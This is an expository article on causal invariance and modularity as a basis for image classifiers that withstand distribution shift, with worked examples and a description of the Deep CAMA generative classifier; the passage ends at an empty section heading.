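# Causal invariance and modularity as a basis for classifiers that withstand distribution shift

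## Distribution shift, causal graphs and two kinds of classifier

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as the name of the animal in it. Engineers fit it to labelled examples and then usually test it on new examples from the same source. It can score very well on that test and still fail when the inputs change in a way that doesn't affect the label. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and then moved the digits vertically or horizontally within the frame. The network could no longer identify the digits reliably, although a person still can. Training on digits moved in one direction improved performance on that kind of movement, but made performance on the other kind worse than training only on unmoved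 digits.

Newer architectures share the weakness. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds that were more or less related to the object. In all 35 vision models they tested, accuracy fell as the background became less related, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from one end of the scale to the other. Six representative models also named the missing object 13.3% of the time from the background alone, in a task with a thousand possible answers. The scale of relatedness is based on the weights of trained classifiers. When the distances come from a dictionary-style taxonomy instead, the accuracy curves take different shapes and no longer show the same steady decline. So the finding is about visual classes as classifiers arrange them, which is narrower than relatedness in the everyday sense.

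Pose has a similar effect. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka and Abbas (2024) found that people recognized such objects well, but most of the networks they tested did not. Google's Gemini 1.5 was the exception. When people saw each picture only briefly, their performance fell to the networks' level.

Position, background and pose are nuisance factors (M), which are causes of the input (X) that can change without changing the correct label (Y). A change in their distribution after training is one kind of distribution shift, in which the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and use.

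### New values and changed correlations

An environment is a setting in which someone collects data, such as one hospital, and it has its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) give the example of a classifier that reads mammograms, where the label might be "cancer" or "benign" and the nuisance factor is the hospital that took the image. They point out that two separate quantities can change between training and use: p(m), how often each value of the nuisance factor occurs, and p(y|m), the distribution of labels given that value.

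A toy data set of coloured shapes illustrates the difference between an unseen value and a changed correlation. The label is the shape, and colour is the nuisance factor. If the training images contain only red and yellow shapes and blue ones appear later, blue is an unseen value, because its p(m) was zero in training and is now positive. In an example from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), every training square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, while the test images mix shapes and colours freely. Every colour appeared in training, but the correlation between colour and shape has changed, so a model that learned to classify by colour will now give wrong answers.

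Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned the distinction into two measurements, which they call diversity shift and correlation shift. Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution. For a nuisance factor with a finite number of values, the definitions come to:

D_div = ½ Σ |p(m) − q(m)|, summed over values of M that occur in only one of the two distributions

D_cor = ½ Σ √(p(m)·q(m)) Σ_y |p(y|m) − q(y|m)|, summed over values of M that occur in both

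In the example with no blue in training, diversity shift is 1/6 and correlation shift is zero if the test colours are equally common and shape is independent of colour throughout. In the example with matched shapes and colours, again with equal frequencies, diversity shift is zero and correlation shift is 2/3. Ye and colleagues estimated both quantities on existing benchmarks and found that one or the other dominated most of them, so a good score on a single benchmark may be weak evidence of how well a classifier handles the other kind of shift. Both kinds can occur together in practice. Jeon and colleagues trained over 100,000 models on single and combined shifts and found that combinations usually hurt performance more than single shifts, although when one shift was much harder than the rest, it largely determined the difficulty.

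A changed correlation does harm because of how ordinary training works. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools the training data and picks the classifier f with the lowest average loss:

(1/n) Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

This formula does not distinguish correlations that will last from those that will not. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, where a network is trained on images that show most cows on green pasture and most camels in desert. The network can reach a low loss by classifying the landscape instead of the animal, but it then fails to recognize a cow on a beach. The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, which is an association between a nuisance factor and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

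They also built a version of MNIST in which the damage is easy to measure. Each image is labelled as a low digit (0 to 4) or a high one (5 to 9), but they flipped the label at random for a quarter of the images, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The same procedure on grey copies of the images scored 73.0% on the test, which shows that it could learn from shape when colour was absent. Shape in this data set is an invariant feature, a function of the input whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered, while colour is not invariant because its relation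 to the label changes between environments.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure because the examples that break a spurious correlation are often rare. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup the classifier handles worst. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested ERM on Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Accuracy was 88.8% on data like the training set and 32.2% on the worst group. They trained from scratch, and a network pretrained on a larger image collection would probably do better than 32.2%.

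In another kind of shift, label shift, the frequency of each label changes while p(x|y) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is more common at one hospital than at another but has the same symptoms at both.

### A graph of what produces the input

Butler and colleagues also describe a hypothetical model for predicting sepsis that loses its accuracy at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there gives different readings for the same patient. Investigators notice that the input data look different and reweight the training examples to match, but this barely helps. The solution is to calibrate the devices, which the investigators could identify only with an account of what produces the data, not from a table of changed frequencies.

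A causal graph is such an account in the form of a diagram. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value, with everything else held still, can change B. The basic graph for classification has three arrows, and all of them point at the input:

Y → X, Z → X, M → X

Y is the label, M is the nuisance factor, and Z stands for the latent causes, which are the unobserved causes of the input other than Y and M. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a handwritten digit, Y is the number, Z is the writing style, and M is a rotation or a move across the frame.

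Each variable has a mechanism, the process that produces it from its direct causes. The mechanism for the input is the conditional distribution p(x|y,z,m): given this number, this handwriting and this position, how probable is each possible image? Together the mechanisms make up the joint distribution:

p(x,y,z,m) = p(y) · p(z) · p(m) · p(x|y,z,m)

Probability theory allows many other ways to factor the left-hand side. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) notes that only the causal split has factors that correspond to actual processes, and that correlations alone do not show which split that is. For example, countries with more storks have higher birth rates, but the same correlation would appear if storks brought babies, if babies attracted storks, or if economic development affected both. The arrows in a graph therefore rest partly on assumptions from outside the data.

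An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts its dependence on its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, in which the knob controls the gas, the gas and the igniter control the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match has intervened on the flame, which no longer depends on the knob. But the knob still controls the gas, and a low flame still leaves the meat rare. Modularity is the property that an intervention on one variable leaves the mechanisms of all the others unchanged. For images, it means that moving a digit does not alter the process that turns number, style and position into pixels, though real data may not satisfy this.

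Setting a nuisance factor is different from observing it, and the notation do(m) marks the difference. In training data M is often tied to Y, either because the label influences it (a species lives in a certain landscape) or because something else influences both. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of 1s and 7s, and that 90% of the 7s are red against 10% of the 1s. A person who learns only that an image is red should conclude that it is a 7 with probability 0.9:

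p(Y=7 | M=red) = 0.9

Now suppose someone paints every image red. Red no longer carries any information about the number, and the probability goes back to what it was before anyone looked:

p(Y=7 | do(M=red)) = 0.5

The mechanisms that generate the training data give the distribution p(y) · p(z) · p(m|y) · p(x|y,z,m). The intervention removes p(m|y), the factor that tied colour to number, and fixes m at red, leaving the other factors unchanged. A classifier that has learned the 0.9 association between colour and number will label too many of the repainted 1s as 7s.

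### Discriminative and generative classifiers

A classifier can arrive at p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, in two ways. A discriminative classifier learns to output it directly. Most image classifiers are discriminative, and ERM trains them by adjusting their outputs to fit the training labels. Such a model only needs to learn which features of the input help tell the labels apart, not how the input arose.

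A generative classifier learns how inputs arise from each label, p(x|y), and obtains the answer from Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

To classify an image, a generative classifier computes p(x|y) · p(y) for every candidate label and picks the label with the largest result. It can ignore the denominator in Bayes' rule, p(x), because it is the same for every label. Suppose a smudged image has probability 0.02 if the digit is a 7 and 0.01 if it is a 1. If the two digits are equally common, the image is a 7 with probability 2/3. If 1s are four times as common as 7s, the products are 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 and 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, and the probability of a 7 drops to 1/3. A generative classifier can therefore adjust to label shift by keeping p(x|y) and replacing p(y), provided that someone knows or can estimate the new label frequencies.

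The generative approach is old, but for a long time no model could represent p(x|y) well for photographs, because it is a distribution over hundreds of thousands of pixel values. Li and colleagues attribute the recent renewed interest to much stronger generative models, like those that now produce images and text.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

The more natural route may depend on the direction of the arrow between X and Y. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) distinguish between causal prediction, from cause to effect, and anticausal prediction, from effect to cause. In their example of causal prediction, the input is a genomic sequence and the output is its splicing pattern, which is how a cell cuts and rejoins the copy it makes of a gene. The sequence is a cause of the pattern. Species differ in their sequences, but the splicing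 machinery has changed little in evolution, so a good estimate of p(y|x) from one species has some chance of working in another.

Schölkopf and colleagues give handwritten digit recognition as an example of anticausal prediction. A person's intention to write a 7 causes the image, so the mechanism is p(x|y). Because p(y|x) depends on both that mechanism and the frequency of each digit, it changes whenever the frequencies do. For such cases, they conclude that it is generally better to model p(x|y) first and then apply Bayes' rule.

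Not everyone accepts this example. In a dialogue Arjovsky and colleagues wrote between two invented students, one argues that most supervised learning is causal because a human annotator looks at the image and then writes the label, so the image causes the label. The other gives the counterexample of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy of the same patient rather than from someone looking at the image. Much of this disagreement is about what Y stands for. The arrow runs from Y to X, as in the graph above, if Y is the number the writer had in mind, but from X to Y if Y is the label an annotator later wrote down.

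### Four positions

Researchers have proposed quite different remedies for distribution shift. Zhang and colleagues model how the label, the latent causes and the nuisance factor jointly produce the input, and rely on modularity to keep the rest of the model valid when the nuisance factor changes. Arjovsky and colleagues compare several training environments to look for invariant features, without using a graph. Li and colleagues fit p(x|y) with a modern generative model and apply Bayes' rule, without a causal graph or knowledge of which correlations are spurious. A fourth option is to keep ERM and train on all available features. Its defenders can cite work in which most algorithms designed for distribution shift did about as well as ERM, a result that Ye and colleagues later set out to explain.

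## The case for modelling how labels and latent causes produce the input

A child who has learned what an elephant is can recognize one in photographs taken in any light and any place. Zhang and colleagues use this example to introduce their causal account of robustness. Light and place are causes of the picture that can change without changing the animal in it, and people allow for them when they identify the animal. A discriminative network has no built-in separation between the effects of these causes and the effects of the label.

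On their account, a perturbation is valid if someone changes the input by intervening on M while leaving Y and Z unchanged. Interventions on Y don't count because they change the correct label. Interventions on Z don't count because they reserve Z for causes that nobody can set artificially in the application at hand, as is often true of genetic causes. A robust classifier should therefore give the right label after any intervention on M. To build one, they propose learning how Y, Z and M produce the input, then using that model to infer each new input's label while allowing for a possible intervention on M.

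### What an intervention on the nuisance factor changes

The derivation starts from the graph in which Y, Z and M are independent causes of X:

p(x,y,z,m) = p(y) · p(z) · p(m) · p(x|y,z,m)

Suppose someone sets M to a particular value m, for example by moving every digit to the top of the frame. By modularity the other three factors stay as they were. Only p(m) drops out, because M no longer varies:

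p(x,y,z | do(m)) = p(y) · p(z) · p(x|y,z,m)

This rule for deleting a factor is called the "truncated product formula". *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* shows that the rule is equivalent to modularity, so anyone who accepts the graph and modularity must also accept the rule.

The classifier does not observe Z, so the next step averages over it:

p(x,y | do(m)) = p(y) · ∫ p(z) · p(x|y,z,m) dz

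Dividing by the same expression summed over all labels y′ gives the new posterior:

p(y | x, do(m)) = p(y) · ∫ p(z) · p(x|y,z,m) dz / Σ_y′ p(y′) · ∫ p(z) · p(x|y′,z,m) dz

Every term on the right belongs to the model of the original data. A classifier that has learned those terms can in principle compute the correct posterior for an untried intervention. But it needs the correct p(x|y,z,m) at the new value of m, which is hard to get if that value never occurred in training.

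If M varies in the new setting instead of staying fixed, a new distribution p′(m) takes the place of p(m), and the posterior averages over it:

p′(y|x) ∝ p(y) · ∫∫ p′(m) · p(z) · p(x|y,z,m) dz dm

A shift can change p(y|x) even when the variable that shifts is unrelated to the label. Suppose there are equal numbers of printed 6s and 9s, in a typeface where each digit is the other turned upside down. Y is the digit the printer intended, and M is the orientation of the page, which does not depend on Y. When every page is upright, an image that looks like a 6 is a 6 with probability 1. That probability falls to 0.5 when half the pages are upside down, and to 0 when all of them are.

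The distribution p(x|y) changes as well. An intended 6 looks like a 6 with probability 1 in the first setting, 0.5 in the second and 0 in the third. The general reason is that p(x|y) is itself an average over M:

p(x|y) = ∫∫ p(z) · p(m) · p(x|y,z,m) dz dm

The distribution of the input given the label alone depends on p(m), so it generally stays the same only if p(m) does. In the example, the distribution given both the label and the latent cause stays fixed, since an upright 6 always looks like a 6 and an upside-down 6 like a 9. A classifier that accounts for the pages being upside down can label every image correctly.

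When Zhang and colleagues describe how to adapt their model to new data, they write that modularity makes p(x|y) and p(x|z) invariant, but modularity guarantees invariance only for p(x|y,z,m). Their prediction formula uses p(x|y,z,m) with an estimate of m, so the imprecision does not undermine the formula. The claim would, however, mislead a reader who fitted p(x|y) alone and expected it to stay invariant.

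However, the posterior stays the same for an image that only one label could have produced, because that label has probability 1 however common each value of M is. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes causal invariance, the assumption that the mechanisms producing the data stay fixed, from inference invariance, the assumption that the rule for inferring an image's causes stays fixed. Inference invariance follows from causal invariance when the mechanism is nearly deterministic and invertible, so that each image has a single possible origin. It fails for a scrawled digit that could be a 3 or a 5, because the best guess depends on how common each digit is in that setting.

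This distinction matters for the moved digits that Zhang and colleagues began with. A 7 near the edge of the frame is still a 7, so the true p(y|x) has hardly changed. The network fails because its training data contained no such images and so did not determine what it should output for them. For unseen values of M, the case for a causal model therefore depends on p(x|y,z,m) being easier to extend to new conditions than p(y|x), and the algebra above does not show that it is.

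### When the label and the nuisance factor are linked

The starting factorization treats Y and M as independent, which training data often contradict. Zhang and colleagues draw two further graphs for such cases. In one, the label influences the nuisance factor, so p(m|y) takes the place of p(m) in the factorization. In the other, both depend on an unobserved common cause U. A hospital that treats sicker patients and owns an unusual scanner affects the diagnosis and the look of the image together:

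p(x,y,z,m) = p(z) · p(x|y,z,m) · Σ_u p(u) · p(y|u) · p(m|u)

An intervention on M deletes the factor that describes how M normally arises. This factor is p(m|y) in the first graph and p(m|u) in the second, where the remaining sum, Σ_u p(u) · p(y|u), equals p(y). Both graphs therefore reduce to the simple graph's expression, p(y) · p(z) · p(x|y,z,m), which is why Zhang and colleagues use the simple graph even when the training data came from one of the others. The reduction would fail if M caused Y, but then M would not be a nuisance factor.

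Other researchers have reached similar results for more general graphs. According to *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (2018), the distribution of the input given all its generating factors stays the same when the distributions of those factors change, even if the factors share causes. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) applies the idea to graphs with many observed variables. The modeller marks each variable whose mechanism may differ between settings (prescriptions, for example, depend on a hospital's policy) and predicts from the distribution that results from intervening to set the marked variables. This distribution is stable across those settings, but the available data are not always enough to compute it.

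There is a further source of correlation that do(m) does not remove. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, assembled training sets of film descriptions by keeping mostly long romances and short thrillers. Length then predicts genre because of the filter, even if neither influences the other and they have no common cause. Suppose someone fixes the length of every description at m and the same filter still operates. The share of each genre among the descriptions that pass is then

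p(y | do(m), selected) ∝ p(y) · p(selected | y,m)

and this still depends on m. Here someone has to remove the filter to break the link.

A change of setting may also replace one correlation with another instead of removing it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) calls it a hard intervention when someone sets a variable to a constant, and a soft intervention when the mechanism behind the variable changes but still depends on its causes. If a new region has different links between animals and landscapes, p′(m|y) replaces p(m|y), and the correct posterior becomes

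p′(y|x) ∝ p(y) · ∫∫ p′(m|y) · p(z) · p(x|y,z,m) dz dm

The mechanism that generates the image is unchanged, but computing this posterior requires knowing p′(m|y). Zhang and colleagues designed their model for manipulations that do not depend on the class and left class-dependent ones to future work. The label frequencies may change too. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) considers settings that differ only in the distribution of the common cause U, and a change in that distribution can alter both p(y) and p(m|y).

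One response is to classify as if M were independent of Y, whatever the new correlation is. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, found that this can fail when a feature mixes the label with the nuisance factor. In their example, Y and M are numbers, and the input consists of two noisy features, Y − M and Y + M. If M is independent of Y, both features rise with Y and a model will use both. In a setting where M averages 2Y, the first feature averages −Y, so it falls as Y rises. A model that is given M can correct for this, but otherwise it needs a combination of the features in which M cancels, such as their sum. Puli and colleagues prove that a classifier restricted to features of this kind does at least as well as one that ignores the input and uses only the label frequencies, whatever the correlation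 between Y and M, provided p(y) and the mechanism that produces the input stay the same.

### An example with shape and colour

The advantages and drawbacks of using the intervention posterior are easiest to see when the input has only two features. Let Y be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each image has a shape and a colour, which also take the values 0 and 1. Shape agrees with Y in 80% of images and colour in 90%, and the two are independent given Y. In the graph, colour is the nuisance factor M, and Z is a quirk of handwriting that reverses the shape in 20% of images.

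Consider an image with shape 0 and colour 1, so that the two features disagree. If Y is 1, the shape is wrong and the colour right, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If Y is 0, the shape is right and the colour wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The coin is fair, so Bayes' rule gives

p(Y=1 | shape 0, colour 1) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69

A classifier trained on these data should predict 1, the label that colour indicates. By symmetry, it should follow colour whenever the features disagree, and when they agree, both indicate the same label. The best classifier for the training distribution therefore always follows colour and is right 90% of the time.

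Now suppose someone sets the colour to 1 without regard to Y. Colour then has no bearing on the label and only the shape counts:

p(Y=1 | shape 0, do(colour 1)) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.20

The answer switches from 1 to 0. The posterior is the same if colour varies at random, with both values equally likely, because the factor of 0.5 for colour cancels. The table shows the results for this image and for each strategy as the link between colour and label changes.

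| How often colour agrees with Y | Probability of this image if Y = 1 | Probability of this image if Y = 0 | Probability that Y = 1 given this image | Accuracy of following colour | Accuracy of following shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 90% | 80% |
| 50% (random) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% | 80% |
| 10% (reversed) | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 10% | 80% |

Both p(x|y) and p(y|x) change from row to row. Using shape gives 80% accuracy in every row because the relation between shape and label is the only one unaffected by changes in colour. No classifier can guarantee higher accuracy across these settings, since none can beat 80% when colour is random.

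Following shape instead of colour lowers training accuracy by 10 percentage points, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the shift is. If later images either resemble the training data or have random colours, following colour still gives the higher average accuracy as long as more than three quarters of them resemble the training data. Even when the colours are reversed, following shape is less accurate than reading the colour backwards, which would score 90% but requires knowing about the reversal.

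Grunenwald and colleagues tested Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant-feature method on real text. In nine combinations of data set and shortcut, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points below ERM on data like the training set and 6.9 to 58.1 points above it when the shortcut was reversed. Grunenwald and colleagues created the shortcuts and reversed them in the test data themselves, and robustness helps most under this kind of change.

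The example also shows that a discriminative classifier can reach the intervention posterior. In *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) weight each training example by p(y) · p(m) / p(y,m), which makes the label and nuisance factor independent. Here an image whose colour matches its label gets 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56, and one whose colour does not match gets 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. With these weights the posterior for the image above is 0.20, the same as under the intervention, and an ordinary discriminative classifier can learn it. Makar and colleagues prove that the best classifier for the reweighted distribution has the same expected loss whatever the link between Y and M, and that no other classifier with this property has a lower expected loss. Their proof assumes that some part of the input carries all the influence of the label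 and that the classifier can recover that part whatever the value of M, as it can with shape here. The method also needs a record of M for the training examples. A designer can therefore use modularity to choose which posterior to aim for, but needs a further argument to prefer a generative model.

### Which conditional should carry over

Schölkopf and colleagues supplied part of that argument in 2012. They consider only two variables, a cause and its effect, and assume that the mechanism p(effect|cause) contains no information about p(cause). If one of these distributions changes, we then have no reason to expect the other to change too. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* illustrates this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations stand at different altitudes in the two countries, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. A model that predicts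 temperature from altitude in one country should therefore work in the other, but a model that predicts altitude from temperature may not.

This is why Schölkopf and colleagues advise modelling p(x|y) first in anticausal problems. They add that p(x|y) may be simpler to describe than p(y|x). If X is Y plus independent noise, and Y and the noise are both uniformly distributed, then the average of X for a given Y is linear in Y. The average of Y for a given X is nonlinear, and its form depends heavily on how Y is distributed.

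With only two variables, p(x|y) is the mechanism and is therefore invariant. Once M is added as a separate variable, p(x|y) becomes an average over M and is no longer invariant, as in the example of the 6s and 9s. The advice to model p(x|y) first therefore applies to changes in how common each label is. Handling changes in position or background requires the larger model with p(x|y,z,m).

The independence assumption can be tested with semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to the labelled training examples. Unlabelled inputs provide information only about p(x). If X causes Y (the causal case), p(x) should contain no information about p(y|x), so the extra inputs should not help. If Y causes X (the anticausal case), both distributions depend on p(y) and p(x|y), so the extra inputs may help. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against other researchers' published results. Among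 26 classification data sets, unlabelled inputs did not significantly reduce errors on the three they judged causal, but did help on several where the label caused some of the inputs or shared a cause with them. In separate regression problems, errors fell on all seven anticausal data sets (p = 0.0156), while the nine causal ones showed little improvement (p = 0.6523).

These results support the hypothesis only modestly. The researchers sorted the data sets by their own judgement, though for the regression problems they did so before the analysis. One comparison had three causal data sets and the other had nine, so the lack of a significant gain is weak evidence that there was none. The experiments also tested learning from a single distribution, so they bear only indirectly on performance after a shift.

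Liu and colleagues object to the arrow from Y to X because corrupting the labels in a data set does not change the images, so the labels cannot be causing them. They prefer a graph in which a latent factor, such as the object's shape, causes both the image and the label. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* describes a similar case, in which a writer decides which digits to write and records a label alongside each one. Whether Y causes X depends on what Y stands for, as in the dispute about annotators. If Y is the intended digit, the training labels are only reports of Y and may contain errors.

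### Searching for a cause that fits

In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) ask how a classifier can handle inputs unlike any it has seen, a problem the derivation left open. They distinguish weak generalization, to new examples from the training distribution, from strong generalization, to inputs outside that distribution's range. Weak generalization resembles interpolation, and a discriminative network with enough data can achieve it even if the function it must learn is complicated. Strong generalization requires the model to learn a rule that holds beyond the training data.

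Kilbertus and colleagues expect to find rules that extend to new conditions in the causal direction, because natural mechanisms tend to be continuous and to apply to any input. The inverse of a simple process can be hard to compute or sensitive to small errors. Multiplying two primes is quick, but no fast general method is known for recovering them from a large product. In many physical problems, a tiny measurement error leads to a large error in the inferred cause. An anticausal classifier that maps images directly to labels has to learn such an inverse, and Kilbertus and colleagues see no reason to expect it to extend to new conditions.

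Their alternative is to search for a cause and check it. To classify a picture of a cat, a program could render each object in a large three-dimensional library from every angle and return the name of the object whose rendering matches. They prove that this works under strict conditions, namely a deterministic causal model that the program can query without limit and a finite set of possible causes. The program can then try every cause and either find one that produces the observed input or establish that none does. They conclude that such a program could not be fooled, since no rendering of a teapot looks like a cat with a little noise added.

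That conclusion also requires every image to have a unique label. The 6s and 9s violate this, because an upright 9 and an upside-down 6 both pass the check. Bayes' rule handles such cases by weighing the candidates instead of stopping at the first match. It can also be read as a search that draws causes from p(y), p(z) and p(m), runs the mechanism, and favours the causes that make the observed image probable. The integral in the intervention posterior sums the results of that search with m held fixed. Since trying every cause is usually far too slow, Kilbertus and colleagues would keep discriminative networks to propose likely candidates and use the causal model to test them.

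The paper acknowledges that direct anticausal learning often works well. Some inverses are no harder to learn than the original process, and a classifier needs only a coarse property of the cause, such as which digit the writer meant, rather than the exact movement of the hand. This weakens the case for forward models, particularly in classification. The paper contains no new experiments and relies on published successes, several of which had a reliable forward model from the start. Physicists estimated the masses and spins of merging black holes by simulating gravitational waves for hundreds of thousands of settings and comparing them with the recorded signal. The Go program AlphaGo could search ahead because it had the exact rules of the game.

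We have no such model for photographs or handwriting, so a classifier has to learn p(x|y,z,m) from examples, which Kilbertus and colleagues admit may itself be hard. They expect the learned mechanism to extend to new conditions because the real one is well behaved. But a network trained only on centred digits may still model moved digits incorrectly.

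## Deep CAMA: a classifier built on that model

Zhang and colleagues built a classifier from their causal account, the deep causal manipulation augmented model, or deep CAMA. It uses the graph in which Y, Z and M are independent causes of X, and neural networks learn the mechanism p(x|y,z,m) from examples. In the version for handwritten digits, Z is a list of 64 numbers and M a list of 32, and none of these numbers has a meaning assigned in advance. Three networks turn y, z and m into separate sets of features, and a merging network combines them into an image.

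### The variational autoencoder underneath

Deep CAMA extends the variational autoencoder, a common kind of generative model with hidden variables. The basic version has one latent vector z with a simple prior distribution p(z), and a network called the decoder that gives p(x|z). Training should make the real images probable under the model, but the probability of an image is an average over every possible z:

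p(x) = ∫ p(z) · p(x|z) dz

This integral is usually too hard to compute. A second network, the encoder, therefore estimates which values of z could have produced the image. Its estimate is a distribution q(z|x), and as *Learning Correlated Latent Representations with Adaptive Priors* (2019) sets out, training adjusts both networks together to maximize

ELBO(x) = E_q [ log ( p(x|z) · p(z) / q(z|x) ) ]

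Here E_q is the average over values of z drawn from q. ELBO is short for "evidence lower bound", so called because it never exceeds log p(x). Suppose z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and produces a certain image with probability 0.1 if it is 0 and 0.3 if it is 1. Then p(x) is 0.2. An encoder that gives both values equal weight yields a bound of log 0.173. One that gives z = 1 a weight of 0.75, its correct posterior probability, yields exactly log 0.2.

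Deep CAMA has two latent vectors to infer, so it has two inference networks:

q(z,m|x,y) = q(m|x) · q(z|x,y,m)

The network for q(m|x) estimates the nuisance factor from the image alone. The network for q(z|x,y,m) then estimates the latent causes from the image, a label and the estimated nuisance factor. Because q(m|x) leaves out y, the model can estimate M for an image that has no label yet. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the causal graph does not justify this shortcut, since two causes of the same image generally become dependent once the image is known. In the example of printed 6s and 9s, an image that looks like a 6 is upright if the printer intended a 6 and upside down if the printer intended a 9, so the right estimate of M depends on Y. For moved digits the shortcut probably does little harm, because a digit's position is visible whichever digit it is.

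### Training on clean and manipulated images

In the simplest case all the training images are clean, which for MNIST means that the digits are centred. Zhang and colleagues then set M to a null value, m = 0, and maximize

ELBO(x,y,do(m=0)) = E_q [ log ( p(x|y,z,m=0) · p(y) · p(z) / q(z|x,y,m=0) ) ]

with z drawn from q(z|x,y,m=0). No arrow points at M in this graph, so setting M to 0 and observing that it is 0 give the same formula. For this reason, the meta-reviewer who assessed Zhang and colleagues' paper for the NeurIPS conference concluded that one could remove the causal notions from the model without changing it.

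The clean objective does not contain q(m|x), and the M network receives only zeros. The model can therefore learn from clean training how each digit looks at the centre in various handwritings, but it gets no examples of how other values of M affect the image.

The training set may also include manipulated images. If engineers know the manipulation, they can set M to the matching value. Zhang and colleagues instead let the model infer M, using

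ELBO(x,y) = E_q [ log ( p(x,y,z,m) / q(z,m|x,y) ) ]

with z and m drawn from the two inference networks. The full objective is a weighted average of the clean objective on clean images and this one on manipulated images. Someone must mark each image as clean or manipulated but need not say what the manipulation was.

That mark determines what M represents. Since m is 0 for every clean image, Z must account for the differences among clean images of the same digit, while M can represent whatever else appears in the manipulated ones. After training on a mixture of clean and manipulated images, Zhang and colleagues took vertically moved digits, kept the inferred z and y, and regenerated the images with m = 0. The digits kept their identity and returned to the centre. However, a reviewer of the paper pointed out that Z could still hold some nuisance information, because the objective does not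 explicitly push Z and M apart.

### Scoring every label

To classify a new image, deep CAMA draws one value of m from q(m|x). For each candidate label c, it then draws several values z₁, …, z_K from q(z|x,c,m) and computes

score(c) = log Σ_k [ p(x|c,z_k,m) · p(c) · p(z_k) / q(z_k|x,c,m) ]

Dividing by q corrects for drawing z from the encoder instead of the prior. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their sum approximates p(y|x), as in Bayes' rule. For a 7 near the right edge of the frame, m should encode the move to the right. The ten scores then measure how well the decoder accounts for the image as a 0 moved to the right, a 1 moved to the right, and so on, in whichever handwriting fits each digit best.

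With a single draw of m, p(m) and q(m|x) are the same for every label, so the formula can leave them out. But a poor draw affects all ten scores. The meta-reviewer asked how sensitive the predictions are to this sampling, but the experiments do not test this.

### Fine-tuning on unlabelled inputs

A model trained on centred digits has little basis for interpreting m when the digits move. Zhang and colleagues therefore continue training after the new images arrive, without labels for them. For an unlabelled image, the objective adds up the possibilities for every label:

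ELBO(x) = log Σ_c exp( ELBO(x,c) )

They again take a weighted average of this and the objective for the labelled training data, and update only the two networks that deal solely with M.

| Network | Role | During fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Y network | Turns the label into features | Frozen |
| Z network | Turns the latent causes into features | Frozen |
| M network | Turns the nuisance factor into features | Updated |
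| Merging network | Combines the features into an image | Frozen |
| q(m\|x) | Estimates the nuisance factor from the image | Updated |
| q(z\|x,y,m) | Estimates the latent causes | Frozen |

Modularity is the reason for this split. Moving a digit does not change what makes a 7 a 7 or how a person's handwriting looks, so the networks that learned those effects should still be right. The model has not learned how M affects the image, since no training set can cover every possible manipulation.

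Modularity alone does not fully justify the split, however, because it implies that p(x|y,z,m) stays fixed as a whole, but not that this mechanism divides into one part for each cause. The architecture adds that assumption. For fine-tuning to work, the frozen merging network must correctly combine new M features with old Y and Z features, even though it has never received such a combination. Zhang and colleagues made the merging network shallow and the other three deep to limit the damage fine-tuning could do to the rest of the model.

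The method also depends on the model's initial predictions, because the objective for unlabelled images weights each label by the probability the model currently assigns to it. If the model classifies most moved 7s as 1s, fine-tuning could teach it a manipulation that turns centred 1s into moved 7s. The frozen networks and the labelled data make this less likely but do not rule it out.

### Moved digits

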